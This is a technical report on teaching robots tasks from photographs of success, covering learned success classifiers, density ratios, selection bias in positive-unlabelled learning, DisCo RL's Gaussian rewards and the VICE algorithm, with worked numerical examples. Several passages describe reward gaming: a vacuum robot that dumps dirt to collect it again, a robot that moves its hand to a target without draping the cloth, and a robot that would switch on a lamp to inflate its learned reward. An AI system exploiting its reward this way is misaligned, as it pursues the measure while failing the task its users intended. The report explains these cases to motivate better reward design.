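# Learning what matters in a task from varied examples of success

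## What does it mean to specify a task by examples of its outcome?

Specifying a task by examples of its outcome means giving a robot, or any other learning agent, observations of the world with the task already done, instead of writing a formula for success. Each observation, most often a photograph, is called a *success example*. It shows the result but not the actions that led to it. A photograph of a finished task also shows many things unrelated to the task, so the learner has to work out which parts matter. If the examples differ in lighting, background and placement, that variation may help it do so.

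### Agents, rewards and classifiers

The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field defines the standard terms. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an *observation* is a partial description, such as a camera image. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as a small movement of a robot arm's hand. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a *policy*, which in current systems is usually a neural network whose weights are adjusted during training. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. At every step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates how good the current state is, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

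Only the reward specifies the task. If the reward changes, the same robot with the same learning algorithm will learn to do something else.

A *classifier* is a model trained on examples to sort inputs into classes. A *success classifier* estimates the probability that an observation shows the task completed. That estimate, or its logarithm, can serve as the reward.

### Why rewards from images are hard to write

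For a program, a photograph is a grid of numbers. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave their robot colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. Each image contains 21,168 numbers, none of which is the position of an object. A hand-written rule such as "reward 1 if the mug is on the coaster" therefore needs a second program that can find the mug and the coaster in the image, in any light. Engineers can add sensors instead. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives examples such as a thermal camera or a scale to judge pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each new task then needs new equipment.

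More measurement doesn't always help, because some conditions are hard to write as a formula. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) gives as examples whether a room is clean and whether a door is sufficiently shut. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about simulators, in which a program can compute the distance between two objects from their poses but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness.

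A formula can also be easy to write but wrong. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum cleaner robot that earns reward for picking up dirt can dump the dirt and pick it up again. Singh and colleagues saw a milder failure with a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they wrote a reward themselves, based on the distance between the robot's hand and a target position. The robot moved its hand straight to the target without draping the cloth over the box.

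The main argument for learning the reward from examples is that people can usually recognise a good outcome more easily than they can program a test for it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a success classifier for each task, such as assembling a computer motherboard, and used its yes-or-no output as the reward. *PAKT* (2026) applies a similar method to four tasks and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's score exceeds 0.85.

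Many of these classifiers also learn from labelled failures, so their users supply more than pictures of the finished task. In *WoVR+* (2026), for instance, every frame before the first success and every frame of a failed attempt is a negative example. This report concerns the harder problem of what a learner can infer when the user has labelled only successes.

### One photograph, many tasks

Suppose a robot arm must put a mug on a coaster, and the user photographs the finished job. The photograph shows the mug on the coaster, along with a lamp, a tablecloth and the robot's gripper, the hand at the end of its arm.

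Singh and colleagues ran nearly this task on a real robot, which had to push a mug onto a coaster. The robot learned from 80 images of success and 25 yes-or-no answers that a person gave during training. After about 90 minutes of practice, it succeeded in all ten test trials. With only the images, the same method failed all ten.

A single photograph of success can leave it unclear what the task is. Suppose the user has supplied only one, and the learner can read five facts off it. Any one of those facts, or any combination of them, could be what the user wants. The table tracks the five facts across two more photographs of success.

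| Possible condition | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | yes | yes | yes |
| Mug at the left corner of the table | yes | no | no |
| Lamp on | yes | no | yes |
| Checked tablecloth | yes | yes | no |
| Gripper open above the mug | yes | yes | no |

If a task is a list of one or more of these conditions that must all hold, the first photograph fits 31 tasks, including "put the mug on the coaster", "put the mug in the left corner" and "turn the lamp on". The second photograph shows success with the mug elsewhere and the lamp off, which rules out every task that requires the left corner or the lit lamp and leaves seven. The third photograph has a plain cloth and the gripper off to one side, so the only task left is "put the mug on the coaster".

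This example is tidy because the learner is given a short list of possible conditions in advance. A real learner starts from pixels, and the list of conditions it might consider has no obvious end. Either-or tasks also cause trouble, because "mug on the coaster or lamp on" fits all three photographs.

More examples of success can show that a proposed condition is too strict, but not that it is too lax, however many there are. For example, every picture of a mug on a coaster is also a picture of a mug on a table, so such pictures can't rule out "put the mug anywhere on the table". To reject that condition, the learner needs something to compare the successes with, normally its own experience of the world. It can then compare how common an observation is among the successes with how common it is in that experience. The ratio of the two is called the density ratio.

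The same ambiguity arises when we infer a goal from behaviour as well as from photographs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. An observer cannot tell whether the mouse's goal was this cheese or any cheese. More generally, the problem is to distinguish a goal with *n* conditions from one with the same *n* conditions plus another.

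### Goal images, success sets and demonstrations

A single goal image is the easiest of the three to provide, since the user only has to take one picture. Researchers disagree, at least in their wording, about what is wrong with it. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a test for robots that tidy and arrange rooms, warns that a goal image may be underspecified, since objects out of view could be anywhere. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, say goal images are over-specified. Both criticisms are right, because a photograph leaves out objects that are out of view, yet specifies far more detail about the visible scene than the task requires and doesn't show which details the user cares about.

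The excess detail does harm if the learner tries to match all of it. Suppose the reward is how closely the current image matches the goal image, pixel by pixel. Turning off the lamp changes nearly every pixel, while sliding the mug just off the coaster changes only a few, so the learner would lose much more reward for the harmless change than for the failure. Xie and colleagues reject pixel distance because it cannot ignore the details that a classifier can learn to disregard.

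Sundaresan and colleagues offer some evidence from a related problem, training a robot policy to imitate demonstrations with a picture of the goal as an extra input. When the scene contained distracting objects, people rated how well the result matched the goal about 1.5 to 1.6 times higher if the picture was a hand-drawn sketch than if it was a photograph. The person who draws a sketch has already left out much of what does not matter.

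To specify a task by examples of success, the user provides photographs of the task done, and the learner works out what matters in them. The photographs should show the task done in different circumstances, which takes some effort to arrange, but the user doesn't have to know how the robot could achieve the outcome. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that a person may use two arms to make the examples even if the robot has one, or find suitable pictures on the internet. Eysenbach adds that the user can even be bad at the task, provided they can look back and pick out the few moments when they succeeded.

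A full demonstration is a trajectory from start to finish. Fu and colleagues say that it shows how to do a task, whereas an outcome shows what the result should be. The last frame of a successful demonstration is itself a success example, so a demonstration contains strictly more information. It is also harder to collect, because someone has to guide the arm by hand or steer it remotely, which Singh and colleagues describe as unintuitive for most people, and that person must be able to do the task with the robot's body.

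Demonstrations can be worth the extra effort. A learner given only outcomes must find out how to reach them by trial and error, which is slow on real hardware. For this reason, Luo and colleagues typically supplemented their success classifier, which defined success, with 20 to 30 demonstrations that helped the robot achieve it.

### Tasks with more than one right answer

Many tasks have no single correct end state. The coaster might be anywhere on the table, and the mug's handle can point in any direction. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) allows for this by defining a goal as a set of world states that are equivalent for the agent's purposes, however much they differ in other respects. A photograph of a successful outcome shows only one state in that set.

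Singh and colleagues designed a task to show this, in which a robot held a book and had to slide it into any of several empty slots on a shelf. The success examples showed books in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the slot nearest to where its arm started. With a single goal image, it would have gone to the same slot every time, even when another was closer.

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, give a version of the idea in which the arithmetic is easy to follow. They fit a probability distribution to the success examples and reward the robot for reaching states that are likely under it. With a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution the reward is

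$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $\mu$ is the average of the examples, and $\Sigma$ records how much each quantity varies across them and which quantities vary together.

Put invented numbers on the mug. Let $c$ be the coaster's position along the table and $m$ the mug's, both in centimetres. Across the examples the coaster's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, while the mug stays within about 1 cm of the coaster's centre. The reward becomes

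$$r = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{100} + (m-c)^2\right].$$

If both objects start at the average position, sliding the mug 5 cm away from the coaster lowers the reward by 12.5 points, while moving them together by the same 5 cm lowers it by only 0.125. The spread of the examples shows that the relation between the two objects matters and their place on the table doesn't, so the user never had to state this. Nasiriany and colleagues also set entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ with absolute value below 0.25 to zero, so a quantity that varies widely and independently of the rest, as the lamp's brightness might, drops out of the reward.

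The calculation requires positions. For images, Nasiriany and colleagues first use a neural network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, so the variation captured by the distribution depends on what information the network keeps.

With only one example, the distribution shrinks to a point and the task becomes reaching that exact state. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov reach the same conclusion in more general terms. They define an *event*, $e_t$, which equals 1 if the task is solved at time step $t$ and 0 otherwise. *Example-based control* means finding the policy that maximises the probability of the event at some future step, with earlier steps counting for more, when success examples are the only description of the task. It matches ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t)$, the probability that the current state solves the task, except that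 the agent isn't told this probability. If the user provides a single success state, the problem reduces to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to reach a given state. The two main algorithms for larger sets of examples, variational inverse control with events and recursive classification of examples, differ in how they estimate success from them.

### What it means for a feature not to matter

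A *task-relevant feature* is a property of the observation that success depends on, such as whether the mug stands on the coaster. A *nuisance feature* is one that success does not depend on, such as the lamp or the tablecloth. Which features are relevant depends on the task and cannot be determined from the observation alone. If a robot has to prepare a desk for reading, the lamp is relevant and the mug is a nuisance.

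The features relevant to a task are often relations between things. Xie and colleagues observe that tasks that involve arranging objects depend strongly on the objects' relative positions and rarely on the robot's pose. For example, a robot has succeeded at putting an object in a container if the object is inside, wherever the container is.

A learned score for success has *invariance* to a nuisance feature if it does not change when that feature changes. Write $f$ for the score. Invariance to the lamp means that

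$$f(\text{mug on coaster, lamp on}) = f(\text{mug on coaster, lamp off}),$$

and that the same equality holds with the mug off the coaster. Invariance alone is easy to get and worth nothing, since a score of 0.5 for every picture is invariant to everything. A useful score also has to fall when the mug leaves the coaster.

A user who photographs the mug on a dozen tablecloths, by day and by lamplight, hopes to get both properties without naming any features. The user is assuming that whatever varies across successes can be ignored, and that assumption needs testing.

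## When does variation across the examples show that a feature is irrelevant?

If a feature varies in the same way in the success examples and in the images the learner compares them with, the variation is good evidence that the feature doesn't matter. Otherwise it can mislead. If a lamp is on in half of the success photographs but less often in the comparison images, it can still raise the score of every lamp-lit scene, as a short calculation with Bayes' rule shows.

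### The density ratio

The learner wants the probability that a state $s$ shows the task done. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})\; p(\text{success})}{p(s)}.$$

The success examples are a sample from $p(s \mid \text{success})$. The overall success rate, $p(\text{success})$, is the same number for every state, so leaving it out changes the scale of the scores but not their order. That leaves $p(s)$, which is how common the state is whether or not the task is done. Photographs of success can't supply this, so the learner estimates it from the comparison set, usually the robot's own experience. If $q(s)$ is how common the state is there, the learned score is the density ratio

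$$f(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{success})}{q(s)}.$$

Training a classifier is a convenient way to estimate this ratio. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and comparison images outputs $f/(1+f)$, so a state equally common in both sets gets 0.5.

Now split the state into a relevant part $x$, the position of the mug relative to the coaster, and a nuisance $n$, the lamp. The ratio splits too:

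$$f(x,n) = \underbrace{\frac{p(x \mid \text{success})}{q(x)}}_{\text{mug factor}} \times \underbrace{\frac{p(n \mid x, \text{success})}{q(n \mid x)}}_{\text{lamp factor}}.$$

The user wants only the mug factor. The lamp has no effect on the score if the lamp factor takes the same value, say $k$, whether the lamp is on or off. Then $p(n \mid x, \text{success}) = k\,q(n \mid x)$ for both settings. Adding the two equations gives $1 = k$, because each set of probabilities sums to one. So the lamp cancels only if

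$$p(n \mid x, \text{success}) = q(n \mid x)$$

for every mug position $x$ that occurs among the successes. Nothing in this condition says that the lamp has to vary a lot.

Suppose the user carefully alternates, so that the lamp is on in 50% of the success photographs. The robot practises mostly by day, and the lamp is on in 10% of its own images, wherever the mug is. The lamp factor is 0.5/0.1 = 5 with the lamp on and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 with it off. A lamp-lit scene therefore scores nine times higher than the same scene in the dark, although the lamp varied as much as it possibly could. If the lamp is on in 10% of both sets, both factors are 1 and the lamp cancels. The less varied photographs teach the right lesson here. (With a small set, even a careful user will miss these percentages by chance.)

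The harm done by the factor of nine depends on how the score is used. Suppose the mug is on the coaster in every photograph and in 5% of the robot's images, so the mug factor is 20. A finished task then has a ratio of 100 in the light and 11 in the dark, for which the ideal classifier outputs 0.99 and 0.92 respectively. Someone who only needs a yes or no would accept both scenes and might never notice the difference. But if the ratio is used as a reward, a robot that can reach the switch gets a higher reward by turning the lamp on.

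The harm is worse when the mug is hard to see. Suppose the camera angle is poor, and the mug appears to be on the coaster in 80% of the success photographs and 40% of the robot's images. Appearing on the coaster then multiplies a scene's score by 2, and appearing off it multiplies the score by 0.33. If this cue and the lamp vary independently in each set, a lit scene in which the mug appears to be off the coaster scores 5 × 0.33 = 1.67. A dark scene in which it appears to be on the coaster scores 0.56 × 2 = 1.11, so the lit scene now wrongly ranks higher.

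### The independence assumption

This is an assumption of conditional independence. Once we know where the mug is, the state of the lamp must not help us tell whether an image came from the user's photographs or the comparison set.

To avoid distorting the score for finished tasks, a feature must be as common in the photographs as in the robot's images of a finished task, not just in its images overall. The lamp could be on in half of the photographs and half of the robot's images, but if the robot manages the task mainly by day, the lamp might be on in only 10% of its images of a finished task. The factors for a finished task are then again 5 with the lamp on and 0.56 with it off. Conversely, an open gripper above the mug may be far more common in the photographs than in the robot's images overall, because the gripper ends up there after letting go. This does not distort the score for finished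 tasks if it is equally common in the robot's own images of a finished task.

The assumption holds automatically if someone goes through the robot's own recordings and picks out, at random, images in which the task is done. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(n \mid x, \text{success}) = p(n \mid x)\,\frac{p(\text{success} \mid x, n)}{p(\text{success} \mid x)}.$$

Success doesn't depend on the lamp, so the fraction equals 1, leaving only the lamp's frequency in the recordings, which are also the comparison set. Photographs from another room or another camera aren't guaranteed to match the comparison set in this way, so any difference between the two settings can have the same effect as the lamp did.

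The examples still need to vary. If the lamp is on in every photograph, the lamp factor for a dark scene is zero, so a perfectly placed mug in the dark scores zero. Including some dark photographs raises that score above zero, and matching the frequencies makes it equal to the score in the light.

### How the user gathered the examples

Researchers have studied much the same problem under the name of learning from positive and unlabelled data. There the learner gets some examples that are known to be positive and a larger set that nobody has sorted. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the labelled positives as a reweighted version of all the positives. Let $w(s)$ be the chance that the user photographs a success in state $s$, and $\bar{w}$ the average of that chance over all successes. Then

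$$p(s \mid \text{photographed}) = \frac{w(s)}{\bar{w}}\; p(s \mid \text{success}).$$

If the lamp is on in 10% of the user's successes but in 50% of the photographs of them, the user must be nine times as likely to photograph a success when the lamp is on as when it is off. A preference for taking photographs in good light is enough to cause this difference.

Work in that field usually assumes that $w$ is the same for every positive example, which Bekker and Davis call *selected completely at random*. Once the robot starts to manage the task, the comparison set will contain some successes, and the classifier trains on them as failures. If the assumption holds and the unsorted examples come from the same population as the positives, this mistake lowers the scores but doesn't change their order.

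Bekker and Davis consider the assumption often reasonable when the positives and the unsorted examples come from two separate collections, as they do here. But one of their examples gives reason for caution. To predict people's socioeconomic status from health records, a researcher might take the positives from health centres in upper-class neighbourhoods and the unsorted records from centres chosen at random. Any peculiarity in how the upper-class neighbourhoods' centres keep records could then act like the lamp. The robot adds a further difficulty, because its experience is not a random sample of any particular population. It depends on the robot's policy, which changes as the robot learns.

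If the user knows how the examples were selected, the learner can correct for the selection. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) treat a labelled example with selection chance $w$ as standing for $1/w$ positives, most of which may be unlabelled. Suppose the user photographs 90% of successes with the lamp on and 10% of those with it off, and ends up with 50 photographs of each. The first 50 stand for about 56 successes and the other 50 for 500, so the estimated share of successes with the lamp on returns to 10%. Bekker and colleagues prove that weighting by the true selection chances gives an estimate of the classifier's error that is correct on average.

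Usually nobody knows these chances. Bekker and colleagues show that learning can still be possible if the selection depends on only a few of the features and some further assumptions hold about how the positives and negatives overlap. If it depends only on the lamp, for example, the learner can split the data by lamp setting and compare lit successes only with lit robot images, which cancels the lamp's effect on selection. But someone has to know that the lamp influenced the choice of photographs, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features that affect selection. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) treats random selection as an assumption to check against the data, and notes that selection may also depend on things the data don't record. In that case even the weaker assumption, that selection depends only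 on recorded features, fails.

The user's behaviour matters as well as the choice of photographs. In Bayes' rule, $p(s)$ should describe the states that the user visited while producing the examples, and Eysenbach and colleagues write it as $p_U(s)$ to make this explicit. The simplest assumption is that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's data. They say earlier work made this assumption without stating it.

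In their example of how it fails, a person tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly deals with shelves near the floor. With invented numbers, if 80% of the person's successes are at eye level but only 20% of the robot's shelving is, the ratios are 4 for the high shelf and 0.25 for the low one. The robot's score for the high shelf is then sixteen times that for the low one, though both are equally good and the high one may be much harder for it to reach.

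Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method also works in cases where the assumption is false. In one simulated task, a robot had to clear an object off a table. They made the success images by deleting the object from the scene, which no robot could do, and putting the gripper in a random position. Their method was still the only one they tested that made progress on the task. Such a mismatch may matter little when the relevant difference, here the empty table, is large and the irrelevant feature, here the gripper's position, varies freely.

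Another of their tasks can be easier to read too much into. The arm had to reach an object whose size changed at random in every episode, and it learned to do so even though it could never reproduce a success example exactly. This shows that the learner picked up something more general than a single image. But the same simulator apparently generated both the success examples and the robot's experience, with sizes from the same range, so sizes occurred with matching frequencies in both. This is the case in which the theory predicts that the nuisance variable, here object size, will cancel.

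The choice of comparison set is also open. Fu and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample negatives for an ordinary success classifier. Their algorithm, variational inverse control with events (VICE), uses the current policy's experience as negatives. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the resulting ratio ranks states by their true probability of success if $p_U(s) = q(s)$. Since $q$ changes whenever the policy does, that equality can't hold throughout training.

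### Reading relevance from spread

A learner can also use $p(s \mid \text{success})$ itself as the score, without a comparison set. This is the more literal version of the idea that whatever varies can be ignored. Nasiriany and colleagues do this in DisCo RL, where they fit a distribution to the examples. They note that ignoring a feature completely corresponds to a uniform distribution over that feature.

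Using the density alone is equivalent to using the density ratio with a uniform comparison set. So the two methods need different photographs. The table gives the score of a lit scene relative to a dark one, with the mug in the same place both times.

| Lamp on in the photographs | Lamp on in the robot's images | Lit to dark, density ratio | Lit to dark, density alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
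| 10% | 10% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

Alternating the lamp across the examples is appropriate when the learner fits a distribution, but may be a mistake when it trains a classifier.

Under DisCo RL's Gaussian reward, a feature that varies independently of the others lowers the reward by its squared distance from the average, divided by twice its variance. The 0.25 cut-off removes such a feature once its standard deviation is above 2, in whatever units the state uses. A lamp position with a standard deviation of 20 cm is removed if the state is in centimetres, but kept if it is in metres, because the standard deviation is then 0.2. Changing units doesn't affect a density ratio, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

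Wide variation doesn't always show that a feature is irrelevant, either. Suppose the task is to open a drawer at least 10 cm, and the openings in the examples are spread evenly from 10 to 40 cm. Their mean is 25 cm and their variance is 75. The Gaussian scores a drawer open 25 cm highest. A drawer open 40 cm scores 1.5 points lower, and one open only 5 cm, which is a failure, scores 2.7 points lower. If the state is in centimetres, the 0.25 cut-off then removes the drawer from the reward entirely, even though opening it is the whole task. A comparison set would have prevented this, because a closed drawer is common in the robot's experience but never appears among the successes.

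A single Gaussian also fits separate clusters poorly. If half of the examples show the mug on a coaster at the left of the table and half show it on a coaster at the right, the Gaussian gives the highest score to a mug on the bare wood between them. For such tasks, Nasiriany and colleagues use a mixture of four Gaussians, which can put a separate peak on each coaster.

The simulated tests of DisCo RL used 30 to 50 success examples per task. With a single Gaussian, the task was for a robot arm to move a red object into a box and ignore three other objects. With the mixture, the task was for an agent to carry an object to any one of four places. With image inputs, the arm had to move its hand to a fixed location despite visual distractions. DisCo RL often did as well as a learner that received the true reward, and it consistently beat VICE.

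That result is evidence that a fitted distribution can pick out the relevant object from a few dozen examples. It is weaker evidence that spread is a better guide than a density ratio, since VICE often failed to learn at all. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because Fu and colleagues developed it with hundreds or thousands of examples.

### Relations need the full covariance

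Spread is especially misleading when success depends on a relation. In the mug and coaster example, suppose the standard deviation is 20 cm for the coaster's position and still 1 cm for the mug's distance from the coaster's centre. The variance of the mug's position is then 400 + 1 = 401 cm², almost the same as the coaster's. A learner that looks at each object separately finds only that both positions vary widely.

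Let $c$ and $m$ be the positions of the coaster and the mug, both measured from their average, which is the same for the two. With separate variances the reward is

$$r_{\text{separate}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{c^2}{400} + \frac{m^2}{401}\right].$$

Including the covariance matrix's off-diagonal entries, which record how the two positions vary together, brings back the form of the earlier example:

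$$r_{\text{full}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{c^2}{400} + (m-c)^2\right].$$

| Scene | Cost, separate variances | Cost, full covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Coaster at its average position, mug 10 cm off it | 0.12 | 50 |
| Both moved 10 cm together, mug still on the coaster | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With separate variances, the reward penalises the failure only half as much as the harmless move. Applying the 0.25 cut-off makes this worse if the units are centimetres, because the inverse variances, 1/400 and 1/401, both fall below it and the reward becomes the same everywhere. With the full covariance, every entry of the inverse matrix is close to 1 or −1, so the cut-off doesn't remove the relation between the features.

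Another experiment by Nasiriany and colleagues directly uses such relations. A robot had to build a given arrangement one object at a time, with a new arrangement in every episode. For each object, they collected 30 to 50 pairs of states, each consisting of a final arrangement and an intermediate state in which that object was already in its final place. A Gaussian fitted to these pairs captures that the object's position in the intermediate state matches its position in the final arrangement, wherever that is. The learner can then infer where each object should go in an arrangement that was not in the examples. The resulting policy completed considerably more of the placement steps than either VICE or a method that tried to reach the final arrangement directly.

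These states consisted of object positions. For images, Nasiriany and colleagues fit a separate variance to each number that their neural network extracts from a picture, but no covariances between the numbers. The method can then treat the gap between mug and coaster as important only if the network happens to represent that gap in a suitable way. Their image task, moving the hand to a fixed location, did not test this.

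### The objection to density rewards

Eysenbach and colleagues object in an appendix that a density reward also favours states that the user visited often. They direct this at Nasiriany's 2020 thesis, which has the same title as the DisCo RL paper and uses the same kind of reward. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$p(s \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(\text{success} \mid s)\; p_U(s)}{p(\text{success})}.$$

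The learner should maximise $p(\text{success} \mid s)$, but the density of the success examples is proportional to that probability times $p_U(s)$, which measures how often the user tries $s$. Suppose the user may put the mug on either a cork coaster or a slate one, and an attempt fails if the mug tips over after the user lets go. The user succeeds in 45 of 90 tries with cork and in all 10 tries with slate. The 55 success photographs show the moment of release, and 45 of them are of the cork coaster. The density reward therefore favours cork by 4.5 to 1, although slate is twice as reliable.

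The formula supports the objection, but Eysenbach and colleagues overstate it when they say the bias applies whether or not the user labelled those states as successes. A state that never succeeds has a true density of zero among the successes, however often the user visits it. It can get a high score only because of a poor fit, as with the mug between two coasters.

A result from Nasiriany and colleagues partly answers this objection. Any reward $r(s)$ equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of a density proportional to $e^{r(s)}$. Fitting a density therefore doesn't limit which tasks a user can express, provided the family of distributions is flexible enough. But the user would have to supply examples in those exact proportions. To make one outcome worth one point more than another, they would need about 2.7 times as many photographs of it. People who take photographs while doing a task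 are unlikely to manage this, so the objection applies fully to them. The objection matters less when someone arranges the examples deliberately and every one is a certain success, though the proportions of the examples still affect the score.

### What the examples alone cannot settle

If a feature is the same in every example, no method can learn from the examples alone that it is irrelevant. When Eysenbach and colleagues generated success examples for opening a drawer, they placed the gripper on the handle every time. The goals "drawer open" and "drawer open with the gripper on the handle" fit those examples equally well. This ambiguity did no harm in their tests, since the arm had to pull the handle anyway and they measured only how far the drawer moved. It could matter for a robot that has to open the drawer and then fetch something to put in it.

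Taking more photographs of the same kind makes this problem worse. If the lamp is on in 10% of the robot's images and in all 20 success photographs, the probability of this happening by chance is $10^{-20}$. A learner that assumes the photographs were selected at random would be justified in concluding that the lamp matters. The assumption is wrong, but the learner can't detect this from the photographs.

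Two irrelevant features that always change together cause a similar problem. Suppose the user turns on the lamp whenever the blinds are closed, so half the photographs show a lit lamp with closed blinds and the other half show a dark lamp with open blinds. Each feature varies as much as it can, but the lamp follows the blinds just as the mug follows the coaster. A full covariance matrix treats both relations as relevant, so it will penalise a lit lamp with open blinds.

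Comparing the photographs with the robot's images helps only if the robot's images have the same pattern as the photographs. If the robot's images contain all four combinations equally often, the two that appear in the photographs get a factor of 2 and the other two get 0. If the robot's images contain only the same two combinations, both get a factor of 1. The score for a lit lamp with open blinds then depends entirely on how the neural network extrapolates, because neither set includes such a scene.

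When there are two valid ways to succeed, the examples also can't show how reliable each one is. The user would have the same 45 photographs of the cork coaster and 10 of the slate one if they had tried cork 45 times without a failure and slate 100 times with only 10 successes. Cork would then be ten times as reliable as slate, rather than half as reliable, as before. Bekker and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for labelled data in general. If the chance of selection can vary freely between examples, a missing label may mean either that the example was unlikely to be positive or that it was unlikely to be selected.

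A record of the failed attempts on each coaster would answer the question. Without one, Eysenbach and colleagues conclude, the learner has to make an assumption about how often the user visited each state. It can assume that the user visited states as often as the robot does or, in their worst-case version, that the user visited them at the frequencies least favourable to the robot's policy.

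## How does variational inverse control with events learn from success examples?

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns a reward by training a classifier to distinguish the success examples from the robot's recent experience. It retrains the classifier every time the policy changes. VICE combines a rule for choosing actions based on the probability of success in each state with a procedure for learning those probabilities from examples.

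### Rewards as log-probabilities

VICE treats the reward as the logarithm of a probability:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is the event that the task is solved at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action. A state that certainly solves the task has a reward of $\log 1 = 0$, and one with a 20% chance of solving it has a reward of $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$. Defining the reward as a log probability hardly restricts the choice of reward, because subtracting the maximum from any bounded reward makes its new maximum 0, and $e^r$ can then be read as a probability. The robot also never has to observe whether the event happened, which suits tasks such as cleaning a room, where the environment gives no signal that the room is clean.

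The user still has to decide when the event should happen, and Fu and colleagues offer three *queries* for this. ALL means the event should happen at every step, which suits balancing on a unicycle. AT means it should happen at one chosen step, such as the last. ANY means it should happen at least once, which is what people usually mean by completing a task.

Suppose an episode has three steps and the event happens independently with probability 0.2 at each. It happens at all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, at any one chosen step with probability 0.2, and at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The best policy can depend on which of these three queries is used.

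| Probability at steps 1, 2, 3 | ALL | AT the last step | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.488 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.676 |

To choose actions, the learner works backwards from the end of the episode. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the events from step $t$ onwards satisfy the query, if the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Let $V(s)=\log\int e^{Q(s,a)}\,da$, which combines the values of all the actions available in a state. For ALL, the equation that carries values back one step is

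$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)+\log \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\left[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\right],$$

and for ANY it is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\!\Big(p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)+p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\left[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\right]\Big).$$

ALL multiplies probabilities, so in the three-step example the running value goes from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.008. ANY adds the probability of succeeding now to the probability of failing now and succeeding later. Its value starts at 0.2, becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and ends at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488. AT uses the ALL equation but counts the log-probability only at the chosen step.

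ANY treats each step as a separate chance. That is reasonable if the robot pushes the mug three times, but less so if the mug sits still and the 0.2 reflects a classifier's uncertainty about one unclear scene. Waiting doesn't make the mug more likely to be on the coaster, yet over three steps the ANY value rises from 0.2 to 0.488.

The equations describe how an episode would look given that the event happened. When actions have uncertain results, such an episode involves good luck as well as good actions, so Fu and colleagues fix the probabilities of each action's results at their true values and let only the policy vary. This is a form of variational inference, which gives the method its name. Under ALL, the policy then maximises the expected sum of the log-probabilities plus its own *entropy*, a measure of how varied its actions are.

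Averaging log-probabilities makes the robot cautious. Suppose tossing the mug gives a success probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while placing it carefully always gives 0.4. Tossing has the higher average probability, 0.455, but its average log-probability is −2.36, compared with −0.92 for placing. The ALL objective therefore favours placing unless the entropy term outweighs the difference.

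Fu and colleagues compared the ANY and ALL queries on two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a running animal with six degrees of freedom had to reach a target position. In Lobber, a robot arm had to throw a block to a target position. They set the event probabilities by hand, as $e^{-\text{distance}}$, so the results concern only the queries. On Lobber, the average distance to the goal was similar, 0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL, but the closest distance was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL. On HalfCheetah, the average was 1.35 for ANY and 1.33 for ALL, and the closest distance was 0.97 for ANY and 2.01 for ALL.

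The direction of the difference makes sense, since ALL, unlike ANY, penalises every step spent away from the goal, but the evidence is thin. In the HalfCheetah figures, the closest distance (2.01) is larger than the average (1.33), which is impossible if both describe the same runs, so something is wrong or unexplained. The Lobber gap of 0.11 is smaller than the spread of about 0.2 reported for each value over five trials.

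### The training loop

When nobody can write the event probabilities by hand, VICE learns them from success examples. It uses a *discriminator*, a classifier that the learner repeatedly retrains to distinguish the supplied examples from whatever the current policy produces.

1. Collect success examples. In the original version, each one includes a state and an action.
2. Run the current policy, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
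3. Train the discriminator to separate the examples from these records.
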